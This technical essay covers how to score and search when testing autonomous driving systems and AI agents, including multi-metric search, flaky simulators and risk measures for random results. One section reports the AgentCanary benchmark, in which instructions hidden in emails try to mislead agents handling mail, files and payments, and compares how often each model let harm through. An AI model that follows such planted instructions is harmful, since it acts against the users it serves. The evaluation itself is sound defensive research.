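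The method's firmest guarantee covers a car that follows another and sets its acceleration by a linear formula. Zhou and colleagues prove that the safe scenarios then form a convex set, so any scenario that lies between two safe ones is also safe. A computer can calculate the volume of such a set exactly, but this took 36 minutes for one second of driving and exceeded the one-hour limit for two seconds of driving. A million random runs came within about 1% of the exact results in under 20 seconds.

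The team also ranked six production cars by safety, using linear formulas fitted to recordings of their adaptive cruise control. The car ranked safest had the shortest preferred gap, 0.47 seconds of travel. Zhou and colleagues attribute its ranking to its strong reaction to differences in speed, but the test design may also have helped. Each run started from a random gap and lasted five seconds. The fitted formula corrects the gap so slowly that, even with a gap 50 metres too long, the correction would change the car's position by less than a metre in that time. The test therefore hardly measured the danger of the short gap at which this car would eventually settle.

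### Mapping the safe conditions

Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) do produce a map in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*. Like the later car-following tests of OpenPilot, their method looks for a *safe operating set*, a set of states that the system never leaves once it starts inside. The algorithm removes states that lead to a collision and adds new safe states that the runs reach. Once 2,302 runs in a row have not changed the set, the tester can be 90% confident that the system leaves it from at most 0.1% of the starting points.

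They tried this on two simulated robots that had to avoid each other. The robots' control method came with a mathematical proof of where it was safe, but the test showed that the real safe set was smaller. When the robots headed towards each other, they needed a larger gap than the proof required, because the proof assumes continuous control and the robots updated their commands only every tenth of a second. A collision rate alone would not have shown where the proof failed.

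When one robot pursued the other, the method needed 5,250 runs on average and classified 1.078% of the collision-free states as unsafe. Plain sampling with 50,000 runs gave a collision rate of 1.089%. The 1.078% appears to be an average over 20 repetitions, which would have taken about 105,000 runs in total, so the close match is less impressive than it looks. The two figures should agree only when all starting states are equally likely, which they are not in real traffic.

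A safe set depends much less on P0 than a failure rate does. Weng and colleagues prove that, given enough runs, testers who make the other robot behave differently will find the same set if their tests include the same actions that could push the system out of it. For a car, the set depends on whether the driver ahead can brake hard, not on how often they do.

The tester still has to decide which actions to include. If other drivers may do anything, almost no state on a public road is safe, because someone can always steer into the car. Excluding such behaviour still requires an assumption about traffic, although a simpler one than a complete probability distribution.

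The guarantee also assumes that the tester controls all the other participants and observes every relevant state, that the system doesn't change during the test, and that no state changes by more than a fixed amount in one step. The map's resolution is limited too. The finest setting in the robot test uses about 250,000 boxes to cover the possible positions and speeds, and adding a third robot would multiply that number by 10,000. A full map for the 426 parameters of the OpenPilot test is therefore infeasible. Even a small map would show a competitor exactly where the product is unsafe.

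## Do several metrics remove the bias?

Extra metrics remove some score bias, but only for dangers that the tester thought to measure. Returning time headway along with time-to-collision (TTC) catches a car that tailgates steadily, but not one that runs a red light on an empty road. The tester also has to use several numbers to decide which scenario to try next and which runs count as failures, and every way of doing this can introduce a new bias.

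### Five ways to use several scores

Suppose a self-parking car with a top speed of 2 metres per second must never come within 1.5 metres of a pedestrian while moving faster than 0.5 metres per second. Each run returns two scores, measured when the car is closest to the pedestrian. The first, f₁, is the distance between them in metres, and the second, f₂, is 2 minus the car's speed, so lower values are more dangerous on both.

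| Scenario | Gap | Speed | f₁ | f₂ | Failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a pedestrian brushes past the stopped car | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 | 2 | no |
| B: the car passes fast but far away | 2 m | 2 m/s | 2 | 0 | no |
| C: the car passes fairly close and fairly fast | 1.2 m | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 | 1.2 | yes |

A *weighted sum* is the simplest way to combine the scores:

f = w f₁ + (1 − w) f₂

A scores 2(1 − w), B scores 2w, and C always scores 1.2. With equal weights, A and B both score 1, and with any other weights one of them scores less. So no weight gives C, the only failure, the lowest score. Changing the units doesn't help, because that only changes the weights. A search for the lowest sum might still run C by chance, but it will tend towards A or B. If the tester defines failure as a low sum, any threshold that counts C will also count at least one harmless run.

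The *worst of the set* is min(f₁, f₂), which is 0 for A and B and 1.2 for C. This suits separate requirements, where breaking any one is a failure. Here the danger comes from the combination, so the tester needs the larger margin, max(f₁ − 1.5, f₂ − 1.5), which is −0.3 for C and 0.5 for A and B.

*Strict priority order* uses a less important score only to break ties. X ranks as more dangerous than Y if f₁(X) < f₁(Y), or if f₁(X) = f₁(Y) and f₂(X) < f₂(Y). If the gap is f₁, A ranks as the most dangerous. Scores with many decimal places almost never tie, so f₂ has almost no effect unless the tester rounds f₁. Priority order works better when the most important question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether there was a collision.

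*Pareto search* compares runs without ranking the metrics. One run *dominates* another if it is at least as dangerous on every score and more dangerous on at least one. The runs that no other run dominates form the Pareto front. None of A, B and C dominates another, so Pareto search keeps all three. NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm for this, generates new scenarios from the runs on or near the front, giving priority to runs whose scores differ most from their neighbours'.

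Dominance becomes less useful as metrics are added. If k scores are independent, a random run dominates another with probability 1/2ᵏ. One run in a pair therefore dominates the other half the time with two scores, but only about 3% of the time with six. With so few dominated runs, the search has little basis for ranking one run above another.

As used in software testing, *many-objective search* gives each requirement its own target. When a run violates a requirement, the algorithm stores that run and concentrates on the requirements not yet violated. In the parking example, the tester would have to supply the combined margin as the target, because separate targets for gap and speed would lead the search to A and B.

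### Mixing scores or keeping them apart

A weighted sum can work well when its parts are different guides to the same failure. Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, present a tool called ATheNA that computes

f = w fₐ + (1 − w) fₘ

Here fₐ is the robustness of the written requirement, and fₘ is a score an engineer designs by hand. If a car must stay below 120 miles per hour, fₐ is the margin to 120, and fₘ could be the average braking minus the average throttle, which pushes the search towards hard acceleration.

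Two versions of ATheNA found 7.9% and 11.9% more failure-revealing tests than a tool that used only fₐ, and 8.1% and 12.1% more than one that used only fₘ. The comparison covered 39 combinations of requirements and input limits from seven simulated systems.

The mixture is a bad definition of failure, though. If a run averages 80% throttle with no braking and peaks at 100 miles per hour, fₐ is 20 and fₘ is −80. With equal weights the mixture is −30, which is below the usual threshold of zero even though the car never broke the limit. The tester can search with the mixture but should use fₐ alone to decide which runs failed.

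Mixing scores is harder to justify when they measure different requirements. In *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied requirements that affect each other, such as avoiding collisions and completing the route. They tested the Interfuser driving system on six simulated roads, using two algorithms that learn by trial and error how to change the car's surroundings. One averaged the rewards for all the requirements, while the other, Envelope Q-learning, kept them separate.

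Averaging and separate rewards were about equally effective in many cases. Averaging tended to produce violations that were more severe, while separate rewards tended to produce a larger number of violations and a wider variety of scenarios.

But Envelope Q-learning still uses weighted sums. It draws new weights at the start of each episode and usually picks the action with the highest weighted sum of expected rewards. Trying many weights probably explains the greater variety. For any one set of weights, it should still pick extremes like A and B over a compromise like C.

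*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) describes MORLOT, an algorithm that keeps a separate reward for each requirement and a separate table of what has worked in which situation. At every time step, MORLOT could change the weather, the light, a pedestrian and the car in front. It usually chose the change using the table for the unbroken requirement that had the highest reward at the previous step. If the rewards were 5 for hitting a car, 3 for hitting a pedestrian and 2 for leaving the lane, it would try to cause a crash with the car. Once it had caused one, it would try to cause a crash with the pedestrian.

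The team tested Transfuser, then the highest-ranked public system on a leaderboard for the CARLA simulator. They compared MORLOT with random search and with two many-objective methods, MOSA and FITEST, that choose all the changes before a run begins. Each method made ten attempts on each of three roads, and each attempt lasted four hours, enough for about 48 simulations. The table shows how many of each method's 30 attempts produced each violation.

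| Violation | Random | MOSA | FITEST | MORLOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the lane | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 16 | 6 | 10 | 27 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arriving late or not at all | 17 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Violating a traffic light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Only MORLOT made Transfuser hit another vehicle or violate a traffic light, but random search made it miss its arrival time more often. The reward formula may be part of the reason. As printed, the reward for a late arrival rises as the car gets closer to its destination, and the reward for leaving the lane rises as the car gets closer to the lane's centre. Both appear to be reversed. If the code does the same, two of the six rewards steered the search away from the violations it was meant to find, and keeping the scores separate would not correct that error.

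The experiment also can't show that separate scores caused MORLOT's success. MORLOT reacted to the car at every step, while the other methods had to plan up to 2,500 steps in advance. Haq and colleagues did not test a step-by-step method with a single score.

*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) later repeated the MORLOT experiment and did not confirm that MORLOT beats random search. This casts doubt on the best-known result in favour of many-objective testing of a driving system. The study also gave a deep-learning algorithm a single objective, and this significantly outperformed random search and learned an effective strategy in most scenarios. MORLOT uses tables rather than a neural network, so it's unclear whether the single objective or the better learning algorithm made the difference.

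*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison for Pareto search, though outside driving. It tested image, language and code models on inputs damaged in four ways, such as blur and noise, at six levels each. With only 1,296 combinations, it could run them all and work out the true Pareto front. The two scores measured how far the model's performance dropped and how closely the damaged inputs still resembled the originals.

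TESTNAV, which searches with NSGA-II, was compared with random search, greedy search and a genetic algorithm. The greedy search and the genetic algorithm used only the smaller of the two scores. The table shows how early each method found the front. A method that found it immediately would score close to 1, and random search scores about 0.5.

| Test and measure of resemblance | Size of front | TESTNAV | Greedy | Genetic | Random |
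|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (SSIM) | 27 | 0.704 | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Images (KID) | 27 | 0.686 | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| Paraphrases (chrF) | 13 | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.693 | 0.526 |
| Paraphrases (BERT-F1) | 12 | 0.651 | 0.782 | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval code (chrF) | 20 | 0.729 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.502 |
| HumanEval code (BERT-F1) | 17 | 0.730 | 0.783 | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| MBPP code (chrF) | 24 | 0.697 | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
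| MBPP code (BERT-F1) | 30 | 0.690 | 0.751 | 0.631 | 0.490 |

Arif and colleagues conclude that Pareto search helps when the front is broad. It won on the fronts of size 24 and 27 and lost on those of 20 or fewer, but greedy search won clearly on the largest front. Three wins in eight is weak support for their conclusion, especially since the team had tuned TESTNAV on these same tests. A search guided only by resemblance, with no information about failures, scored as high as 0.771. TESTNAV never scored above 0.730, so the simpler search must have beaten it at least once.

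### Why a Pareto front misses most failures

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* that even a search that finds the whole Pareto front may miss most of the failures. Their argument holds only if the search optimises several scores by Pareto dominance and the failures fill a region with as many dimensions as there are scores.

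With two scores, every run is a point on a plane. A requirement like the one for the parking car defines an area of that plane as failures. The Pareto front is at most a curve, because for each gap it keeps only the run with the highest speed. A curve has no area, so a search that converges on the front leaves most of the failure region unexplored. If we divide that region into a 50-by-50 grid, the front can pass through at most 99 of the 2,500 cells, or about 4%.

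The argument is sound but incomplete, because a search also runs many scenarios before it reaches the front. To find out how much a search covers in practice, Sorokin and colleagues ran tests on an industrial valet-parking system and a classifier of handwritten digits. The parking scenario had three parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking.

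They ran a grid of inputs across the whole space and kept the failing ones as a reference set. Their coverage measure is the average distance from each reference failure to the nearest failure the search found, so a lower value means better coverage. Suppose the reference failures occur at car speeds of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 metres per second. A search that finds a hundred failures, all at 3, has an average distance of 1. A search that finds only two, at 1.5 and 2.5, covers the region better, with an average of 0.3.

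The team used three definitions of failure for each system, from loose to strict. On the digits, random search covered the failures better than NSGA-II under all three. On the parking system, random search was better under one definition and equal under the other two. Rewarding diversity in NSGA-II and adding new scenarios narrowed the difference by 52.1% on average, but NSGA-II still did not beat random search. OMOPSO, a Pareto method modelled on swarms, did not beat it either.

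Random search does well here because it spreads its runs evenly and the failures are common enough for it to find. When failures are rare, as in a mature driving system, a thousand random runs would probably find none, so this result gives little support for using random search there. It is still a good reason not to assume that a Pareto front shows where all the failures are.

A related experiment seems to point the other way. In *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines*, Sorokin and Kerscher (2024) alternated NSGA-II with a classifier that predicts which scenarios will fail, and sampled at random inside the predicted region. On a valet-parking system with the same three parameters, about 1,000 simulations found 93 distinct failures on average, compared with 69 for an earlier method that used decision trees and 28 for random search.

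The two results are compatible. Sorokin and Kerscher counted failures as distinct if their scores fell in different cells of a grid, whereas the coverage study measured distances between scenarios. Two failures can have different scores even if they come from almost the same scenario. The classifier also makes the search sample throughout the failure region, rather than along its edge as Pareto search does.

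MORLOT doesn't use Pareto dominance, so the argument about dimensions doesn't apply to it. But its coverage is still limited, because it keeps only the shortest run that violates each requirement and then moves on. With six requirements, it stores at most six failures. If a car hits pedestrians both in low sun and in heavy rain, one attempt will report only one of these faults.

### Counting several kinds of failure

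None of these searches estimates how often failures occur. If a failure means breaking any of k requirements, and pᵢ is the probability of breaking requirement i, the overall failure probability p lies between two limits:

largest pᵢ ≤ p ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

For example, if a car crashes in 1 of 10,000 runs and runs a red light in 3 of 10,000, p is between 3 and 4 in 10,000, depending on how many runs include both. If 40% of the crashing runs also include a red light violation, p is 1 + 3 − 0.4 = 3.6 in 10,000. To find that 40%, the tester has to check the same runs for both violations.

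The tester can also estimate p directly by running AMS with the smallest of the k margins as the score. This score falls below zero exactly when the car breaks at least one requirement. However, the sample of failing runs will contain mostly common failures and few rare ones. If red-light violations occur in 3 of 10,000 runs and serious crashes in 1 of a million, a sample of 450 failing runs will include only one or two serious crashes.

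A separate AMS search for each requirement avoids this but takes more runs. Under the assumptions used earlier, each search takes 29,700 runs to estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000, so six searches take 178,200.

Several metrics also give chance more opportunities to mislead. Whether the tester needs to correct for this depends on the claim:

- A regulator who approves a car only if it passes a 95%-confidence test on every requirement needs no correction to keep out unsafe cars. A car that exceeds any one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit. But a safe car is more likely to fail something through bad luck.
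- A tester who states upper limits for six failure rates, and wants 95% confidence that all six hold together, does need one. The simple *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted 5% error by six. With no failures, showing that every rate is below 1 in 10,000 then takes about 47,900 random runs instead of 30,000. The same runs serve all six metrics, so the cost rises by only 60%.
- A tester who compares two versions of a car on ten metrics and reports whichever ones changed also needs a correction, for the same reason as one who checks many groups of victims.

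Haq and colleagues ran 18 significance tests to compare methods in the MORLOT study, six on each road. *Holm's method* corrects for running many tests by comparing the smallest p-value with 5%/18, the next with 5%/17, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. All nine of MORLOT's wins remain significant after this correction, but the team's finding that MOSA did significantly worse than random search on the right turn does not. Even so, the replication did not confirm MORLOT's advantage over random search. The correction guards against chance results within one experiment, but not against results that depend on how the experiment was set up.

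### What separate scores preserve

Tests of software agents show how much a total score can hide. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on twelve language models. The agents had to handle email, files and payments while attackers tried to mislead them. Each run gets separate scores for whether the agent prevented harm, recognised the risk and completed the legitimate task. For most types of task, these scores have weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in the total.

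Here are two of the models on 181 tasks in which attackers hid instructions in material that the agent had to read, such as an email:

| | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome safety | 99.2 | 90.1 |
| Risk awareness | 47.2 | 61.5 |
| Usefulness | 80.7 | 92.7 |
| Published total | 84.8 | 84.9 |
| Tasks with an unsafe outcome | 2 (1.1%) | 19 (10.5%) |

The totals are almost identical, but the second agent let harm through more than nine times as often. (The weights applied to GPT-5.4's averages give 85.1, not the published 84.8.) The ranking also depends on the weights. If outcome safety counted for 0.8 and the other two scores for 0.1 each, GPT-5.4 would lead by about 5 points. If it counted for 0.4 and the others for 0.3 each, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would lead by about 4.

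Separate scores also reveal agents that stay safe without noticing the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 on outcome safety with all three wordings of the hidden instructions, but below 25 on awareness. Li and colleagues worry that such an agent may be vulnerable to more adaptive attacks. That is plausible, but awareness does not reliably indicate safety. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest awareness of the twelve models on the tasks in the table and still allowed more harm than most of them.

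The three scores are less independent than three separate measurements would be, because one language model, Claude Opus 4.6, assigned all of them after reading the full record of each run. A single misreading could therefore distort all three. Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the twelve models tested, and it ranked first overall. The team chose it as the judge because its judgements were the most stable and the closest to human judgements in a small internal trial, but a check with a different judge would make the ranking more convincing.

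### What the extra numbers give away

Six 64-bit scores can provide up to 384 bits per run instead of 64, but what the scores measure matters more than their number. In the earlier braking example, a tester needed two runs to work out a car's reaction delay and braking rate from its minimum distance to an obstacle. If each run also returns the peak deceleration, the tester needs only one run, because the peak deceleration gives the braking rate and the minimum distance can then be used to find the delay.

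Metrics for a single component reveal even more. If a test of OpenPilot had returned a score for vision errors along with the TTC, a tester could have begun to separate vision faults from planning faults without the source code or debug output. That would help a regulator judge whether a fix addresses the cause, but it would also show a competitor which part of the product is weak.

The search methods need very different amounts of data from each run. For a weighted sum or the smallest margin, the manufacturer can do the calculation itself and return one number. Pareto search normally needs all k scores. MORLOT needs much more, because at each step it reads six numbers for the tested car's position, speed and acceleration, plus six rewards. Over 2,500 steps that comes to 30,000 numbers per run, not counting data about the surroundings. Researchers have used similar records to imitate simple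 controllers.

Producing even a few scores can also require extensive access. AgentCanary reports three numbers per run, but its judge reads a record of everything the agent did. If the agent's developer ran the judge to keep that record private, an outside tester would have to trust the scores.

As a compromise, a driving test could return the smallest margin for every run and, only when the car fails, a list of the requirements it broke. With six requirements there are 63 possible lists, so this adds less than 6 bits to a failing run and gives the tester no extra information about passing runs. AMS can use the margin to estimate p, and the lists show how p divides among the requirements and how often they fail together. To study a rare but serious kind of failure, the tester would still need a separate search, and the manufacturer would have to reveal the margin for the requirement involved.

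## What changes when the score is random?

The formulas for p treat the score as a fixed function of the scenario, so running X twice gives the same f(X) twice. Corso and colleagues make the same assumption in their survey, where only disturbances in the environment can change a result. This assumption often fails in real tests. Driving software may make random choices or process its messages in a different order each time, and the simulator may not reproduce a run exactly either.

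To remedy the bias of a single score, Norden and colleagues suggest a "stochastic framework" in which f itself comes from a probability distribution. They add that it is particularly useful for nondeterministic driving systems. This combines two kinds of randomness, one in the car's behavior and one in the choice of metric. If the car behaves randomly, one scenario can produce several scores under the same metric, and a tester can repeat the run to measure how often each occurs. If the tester draws the metric at random, say TTC in one run and minimum distance in the next, the tester chooses the probabilities, and no experiment can show whether they are right.

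### Adding chance to the failure probability

Let S stand for everything random in a run apart from the scenario. Programs usually generate random numbers from a *seed*, a starting number that determines the whole sequence, so S can simply be the seed. The failure probability becomes

p = P( f(X, S) < γ )

where X comes from P0 and S from its own distribution. Each scenario now has a failure probability of its own,

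q(X) = P( f(X, S) < γ, given X )

and p is the average of q(X) over P0.

Suppose a car fails a certain scenario in 30% of runs. A tester who runs the scenario once has a 70% chance of missing the failure. With ten runs, that chance falls to 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%.

Running every scenario ten times would be a mistake when estimating p. Suppose q is 30% in 1% of scenarios and the car never fails in the others, so p is 0.3%. Suppose also that a tester can do 10,000 runs.

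| How the tester spends the runs | Failing scenarios found, on average | Relative error of p |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 scenarios, once each | 30 | 18% |
| 1,000 scenarios, ten times each | 9.7 | 35% |

The tester learns less about p from repeating one scenario than from running new ones. Plain sampling therefore needs no change, as long as every run uses a fresh seed.

### Making the seed part of the scenario

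AMS also works if the tester can set the seed. The tester treats the pair (X, S) as the scenario, where S is the seed, which makes f a fixed function again. To move a copy, AMS can change X slightly and keep the seed, or keep X and draw a new seed. Both moves preserve the joint distribution of X and S, so the earlier argument that AMS is right on average still applies. Anyone can replay a failure by sending the same pair again.

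Neighboring seeds, such as 17 and 18, produce unrelated random numbers, so a small change to the seed doesn't make a small change to the run. If chance matters a lot, AMS will probably work better when it can adjust the random numbers themselves, such as the delay of each message, rather than the seed.

If the tester can't set the seed, the estimate depends on whether the program stores each scenario's score or runs the scenario again. The algorithm that Norden and colleagues published evaluates the scores of all the scenarios at the start of every round, and a program could do this either way. Both ways give the same answer with a repeatable simulator, but not with a random one. Suppose chance alone decides the score, which falls below L1 in half of all runs and below γ in a tenth of them, so p is 0.1. AMS keeps the runs below L1, which gives a first factor of 0.5. If the program looks up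 the old scores, a fifth of the remaining runs are below γ, and the estimate is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is correct. If it runs those scenarios again, only a tenth of the new scores are below γ, and the estimate is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

Looking up the old scores avoids this error if the randomness in each run is independent, but it also keeps scores that were low by chance. Suppose a scenario and its neighbours score below the current level in only 1% of runs, and AMS happens to get one of those runs, so it keeps the scenario and copies it. Each attempt to move a copy has at most a 1% chance of success, so after ten attempts at least 90% of copies haven't moved. The sample can fill up with copies of one fluke, which makes the estimates vary more, and engineers who replay the recorded failure will usually see the system pass.

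Setting the seed doesn't always make a simulator repeatable. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) distinguishes intended from unintended randomness. A simulated laser scanner that occasionally drops weak measurements is random on purpose, and a seed can control it. Bugs cause unintended variation, and so does parallel computing, because operations may finish in a different order each time. A seed doesn't control this variation. The fixed order of execution in the OpenPilot test removed some of it. A simulator could instead draw each message delay from a seeded distribution. The delays would then count towards p, and engineers could still replay every failure.

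### How often results fail to repeat

Osikowicz and colleagues ran 220 benchmark scenarios ten times each in CARLA, with a neural network called TransFuser++ driving the car. In 96 of the scenarios (43.6%), the number of safety violations varied between runs. Collisions with other vehicles were among the violations that varied most. In one scenario, another car cuts in from the next lane. During one run, it pulled ahead of the tested car and caused a severe crash. During another, it stayed further back, and the collision was mild enough for the tested car to finish its route.

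All 220 scenarios diverged at least slightly, 217 of them within the first three observations. The researchers therefore attribute this mainly to how the simulator sets up a scenario. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a different driving program, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave varying results.

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) counted scenarios that both passed and failed in ten runs. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reran each of 658 collisions nine times. Eight test generators had found these collisions in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system.

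| Study | Simulator and driving system | Share of scenarios with varying results |
|---|---|---|
| Osikowicz and colleagues | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 43.6% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | MetaDrive, built-in driver | 0.3% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, built-in driver | 4–16%, depending on the requirement |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Pylot | 0–6% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Transfuser | 0–40% |
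| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, built-in driver | 22–74% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, lane keeping only | 1% |
| Huai and colleagues | Apollo's built-in simulator | 28.4% of collisions missing from at least one rerun |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because Osikowicz and colleagues also count scenarios that failed every time but with different numbers of violations. Ten runs also often miss rare variations, since a scenario that fails in 1% of runs has about a 90% chance of passing all ten.

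Factors other than the simulator can also make the score random. Apollo's planning software gives the same output for the same input, but its inputs arrive at slightly different times in each run. In one scenario the car avoided a collision in 16 of 20 runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes an elevator dispatcher whose simulator is fully repeatable. The dispatcher uses a genetic algorithm, which searches partly at random, so it can send different elevators to the same calls.

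The computer running the simulation can also affect the score. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, found significant variation between CARLA runs that had the same starting conditions and history of events. Osikowicz and colleagues point out that a simulator which schedules its work by real time instead of simulated time can behave differently on slow and fast machines. The same test could then return a different p on a busy server than on an idle one.

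Random behaviour that also occurs on the road belongs in p, but simulator faults don't. A tester who receives only a score can't tell the two apart. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 scenarios with varying scores. In one, the streets disappeared and the car was off the ground. In eleven, vehicles became unstable, for example by spinning around. The other 28 looked like ordinary driving.

Some researchers discard scenarios whose results vary, as *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) did with 1% to 5% of its test cases. This makes sense for a dataset that needs a definite label for each case, but it can make an estimate of p badly wrong. In the example where 1% of scenarios fail 30% of the time, discarding every scenario with mixed results would give an estimated failure rate of zero.

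*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes looking for failures that several simulators agree on. This should filter out failures caused by a fault in one simulator, but it may also remove a real failure that only the most realistic simulator can reproduce. Huai and colleagues record the messages inside Apollo during a failing run and replay them to the planning software alone. The replays reproduced the faulty plan every time in all 658 cases. However, this method requires access to the internal messages and tests one component instead of the whole car.

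### Summarising repeated scores

To rank scenarios, a tester has to combine each scenario's scores from repeated runs into one number. Suppose scenario A has a minimum TTC of 0 seconds in 20% of runs and 3 seconds in the rest, while scenario B always scores 1 second. A has the better average, 2.4 seconds, but the car crashes only in A.

Four common summaries, with α for a share of the runs such as 10%, are:

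mean: m = E[ f ]

failure probability: q = P( f < γ )

quantile: v(α) = the lowest score v for which P( f ≤ v ) ≥ α

conditional value-at-risk: c(α) = (1/α) × ∫ v(u) du, for u from 0 to α

The quantile is also called *value-at-risk*, a term from finance. *Conditional value-at-risk* is the average score in the worst share α of the runs.

| Summary | A | B | Which looks more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
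| Mean | 2.4 s | 1 s | B |
| Failure probability, γ = 0.1 s | 20% | 0% | A |
| 10% quantile | 0 s | 1 s | A |
| 25% quantile | 3 s | 1 s | B |
| Conditional value-at-risk, worst 25% | 0.6 s | 1 s | A |
| Conditional value-at-risk, worst 50% | 1.8 s | 1 s | B |

The 25% quantile misses the crashes because they make up only 20% of the runs. Conditional value-at-risk includes them, but if α is above 30%, the safe runs outweigh them and A looks safer again. With TTC, the mean also becomes infinite if the vehicles are never on course to touch in even a single run, because that run scores infinity.

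The failure probability ranks A and B correctly but doesn't measure how badly a run fails. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) makes a similar point about quantiles, using two systems that have the same high probability of meeting a requirement by a comfortable margin but differ in what happens otherwise. For example, suppose both have a robustness of 2 metres in 96% of runs. In the remaining 4%, one violates the requirement by 10 centimetres and the other by 3 metres. The failure probability is 4% for both and the 5% quantile is 2 metres for both, but the conditional value-at-risk for the worst 5% is 0.32 metres for the first system and −2 metres for the second. Conditional value-at-risk can't replace the failure probability, because it is positive for the first system even though that system fails in 4% of runs.

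*STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) applies these measures to the robustness of a system that behaves randomly and shows how to estimate the value-at-risk from data. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) defines risk over a whole requirement, whereas some earlier work limited the risk of each elementary condition in it. The difference can be large. If a car has an independent 1% chance of being too close to another car at each of 200 time steps, it has an 87% chance of being too close at least once.

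Measuring the worst runs of a single scenario takes many repeats. A tester needs 59 runs to be 95% confident that the lowest score seen is at or below the 5% quantile. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each, so 59 runs would take almost 13 hours.

### New scenarios or more repeats?

Amini and colleagues compared running each random scenario once with running it ten times and keeping the lowest score. With Pylot, a driving system made of separate modules, single runs found 19 scenarios in which the car came too close to another vehicle, and repeated runs found 66. But the repeated runs took 10,000 simulations instead of 1,000. At the same rate, 10,000 single runs of new scenarios would have found about 190.

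Some of the larger differences reported in the paper are hard to believe. With CARLA's built-in driver, ten runs per scenario found 645 failures of the same kind, while single runs found none. Yet by the paper's own count, only 66 of 1,000 scenarios gave mixed results. A scenario that fails all ten runs would also fail a single run, so the repeats should have added roughly 66 failures at most.

Keeping the lowest of ten scores also changes what the test measures, because a scenario that fails in 10% of runs has a 65% chance of counting as a failure. This helps find failures, but the share of scenarios counted as failures is much higher than p.

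A tester can save runs by repeating only some scenarios. Amini and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters and first score whether further runs would give different scores. If so, the method runs the scenario again, and after each repeat a second classifier uses the spread of the scores to determine whether to continue. On three test setups, the classifiers that used a single run reached F1 scores of 82% to 96%. F1 combines the share of varying scenarios that a classifier flags with the share of flagged scenarios that do vary. The parameters matter because a first score of 3 seconds in scenario A would not, by itself, indicate that other runs crash.

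Osikowicz and colleagues recommend a trial before the main experiment, with at least 30 scenarios and 10 runs of each. At five minutes per run, this takes at least 25 hours.

Repeats matter most when engineers check a fix. A scenario that fails 30% of the time will pass a single rerun 70% of the time even if the software hasn't changed. The chance of such a false success drops below 5% only when engineers require nine passes in a row. In Huai and colleagues' study, between 9% and 14% of the collisions disappeared in any given rerun of unchanged software, so a team that tested a useless update once could think it had fixed about a tenth of them.

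### Drawing the metric at random

The other reading of the 2019 proposal leaves the car alone and randomises the metric. If the tester draws metric i with probability wᵢ, and pᵢ is the failure probability under that metric with its own threshold, the test estimates

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

In the earlier example of a million runs, the failure rate was 521 per million for a gap below 3 metres, 21 for a low TTC and 1 for a serious impact. If the tester draws one of the three metrics at random with equal probability, the overall failure rate is 181 per million. If the tester draws the impact metric 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, it is 55 per million.

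Drawing the metric at random averages out the quirks of individual metrics. Steady tailgating never counts as a failure under TTC and always does under the gap metric, but now it counts in a third or a tenth of the draws, depending on the distribution. However, the tester has only replaced the choice of a metric with the choice of a distribution. The two cars compared earlier had TTC failure rates of 21 and 10 per million, and serious-impact rates of 1 and 5 per million. If the tester draws only from these two metrics, the second car looks safer until the probability of drawing the impact metric exceeds 73%, and then the first does. If none of the metrics measures a danger, the test will miss it under any distribution.

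The tester can also draw random weights for a weighted sum. This spreads a search over different combinations, but it can't find a failure that every weighted sum misses. In the parking example, no choice of weights gave the only real failure the lowest score, so random weights won't either.

Drawing a metric at random also adds noise. If the simulator checked all the metrics in every run and returned the weighted share that failed, the average result would be the same and the estimates would vary less. The better argument for a random metric is that a manufacturer that doesn't know which score the tester will use can't tune its car to that score, although it can still tune to the average.

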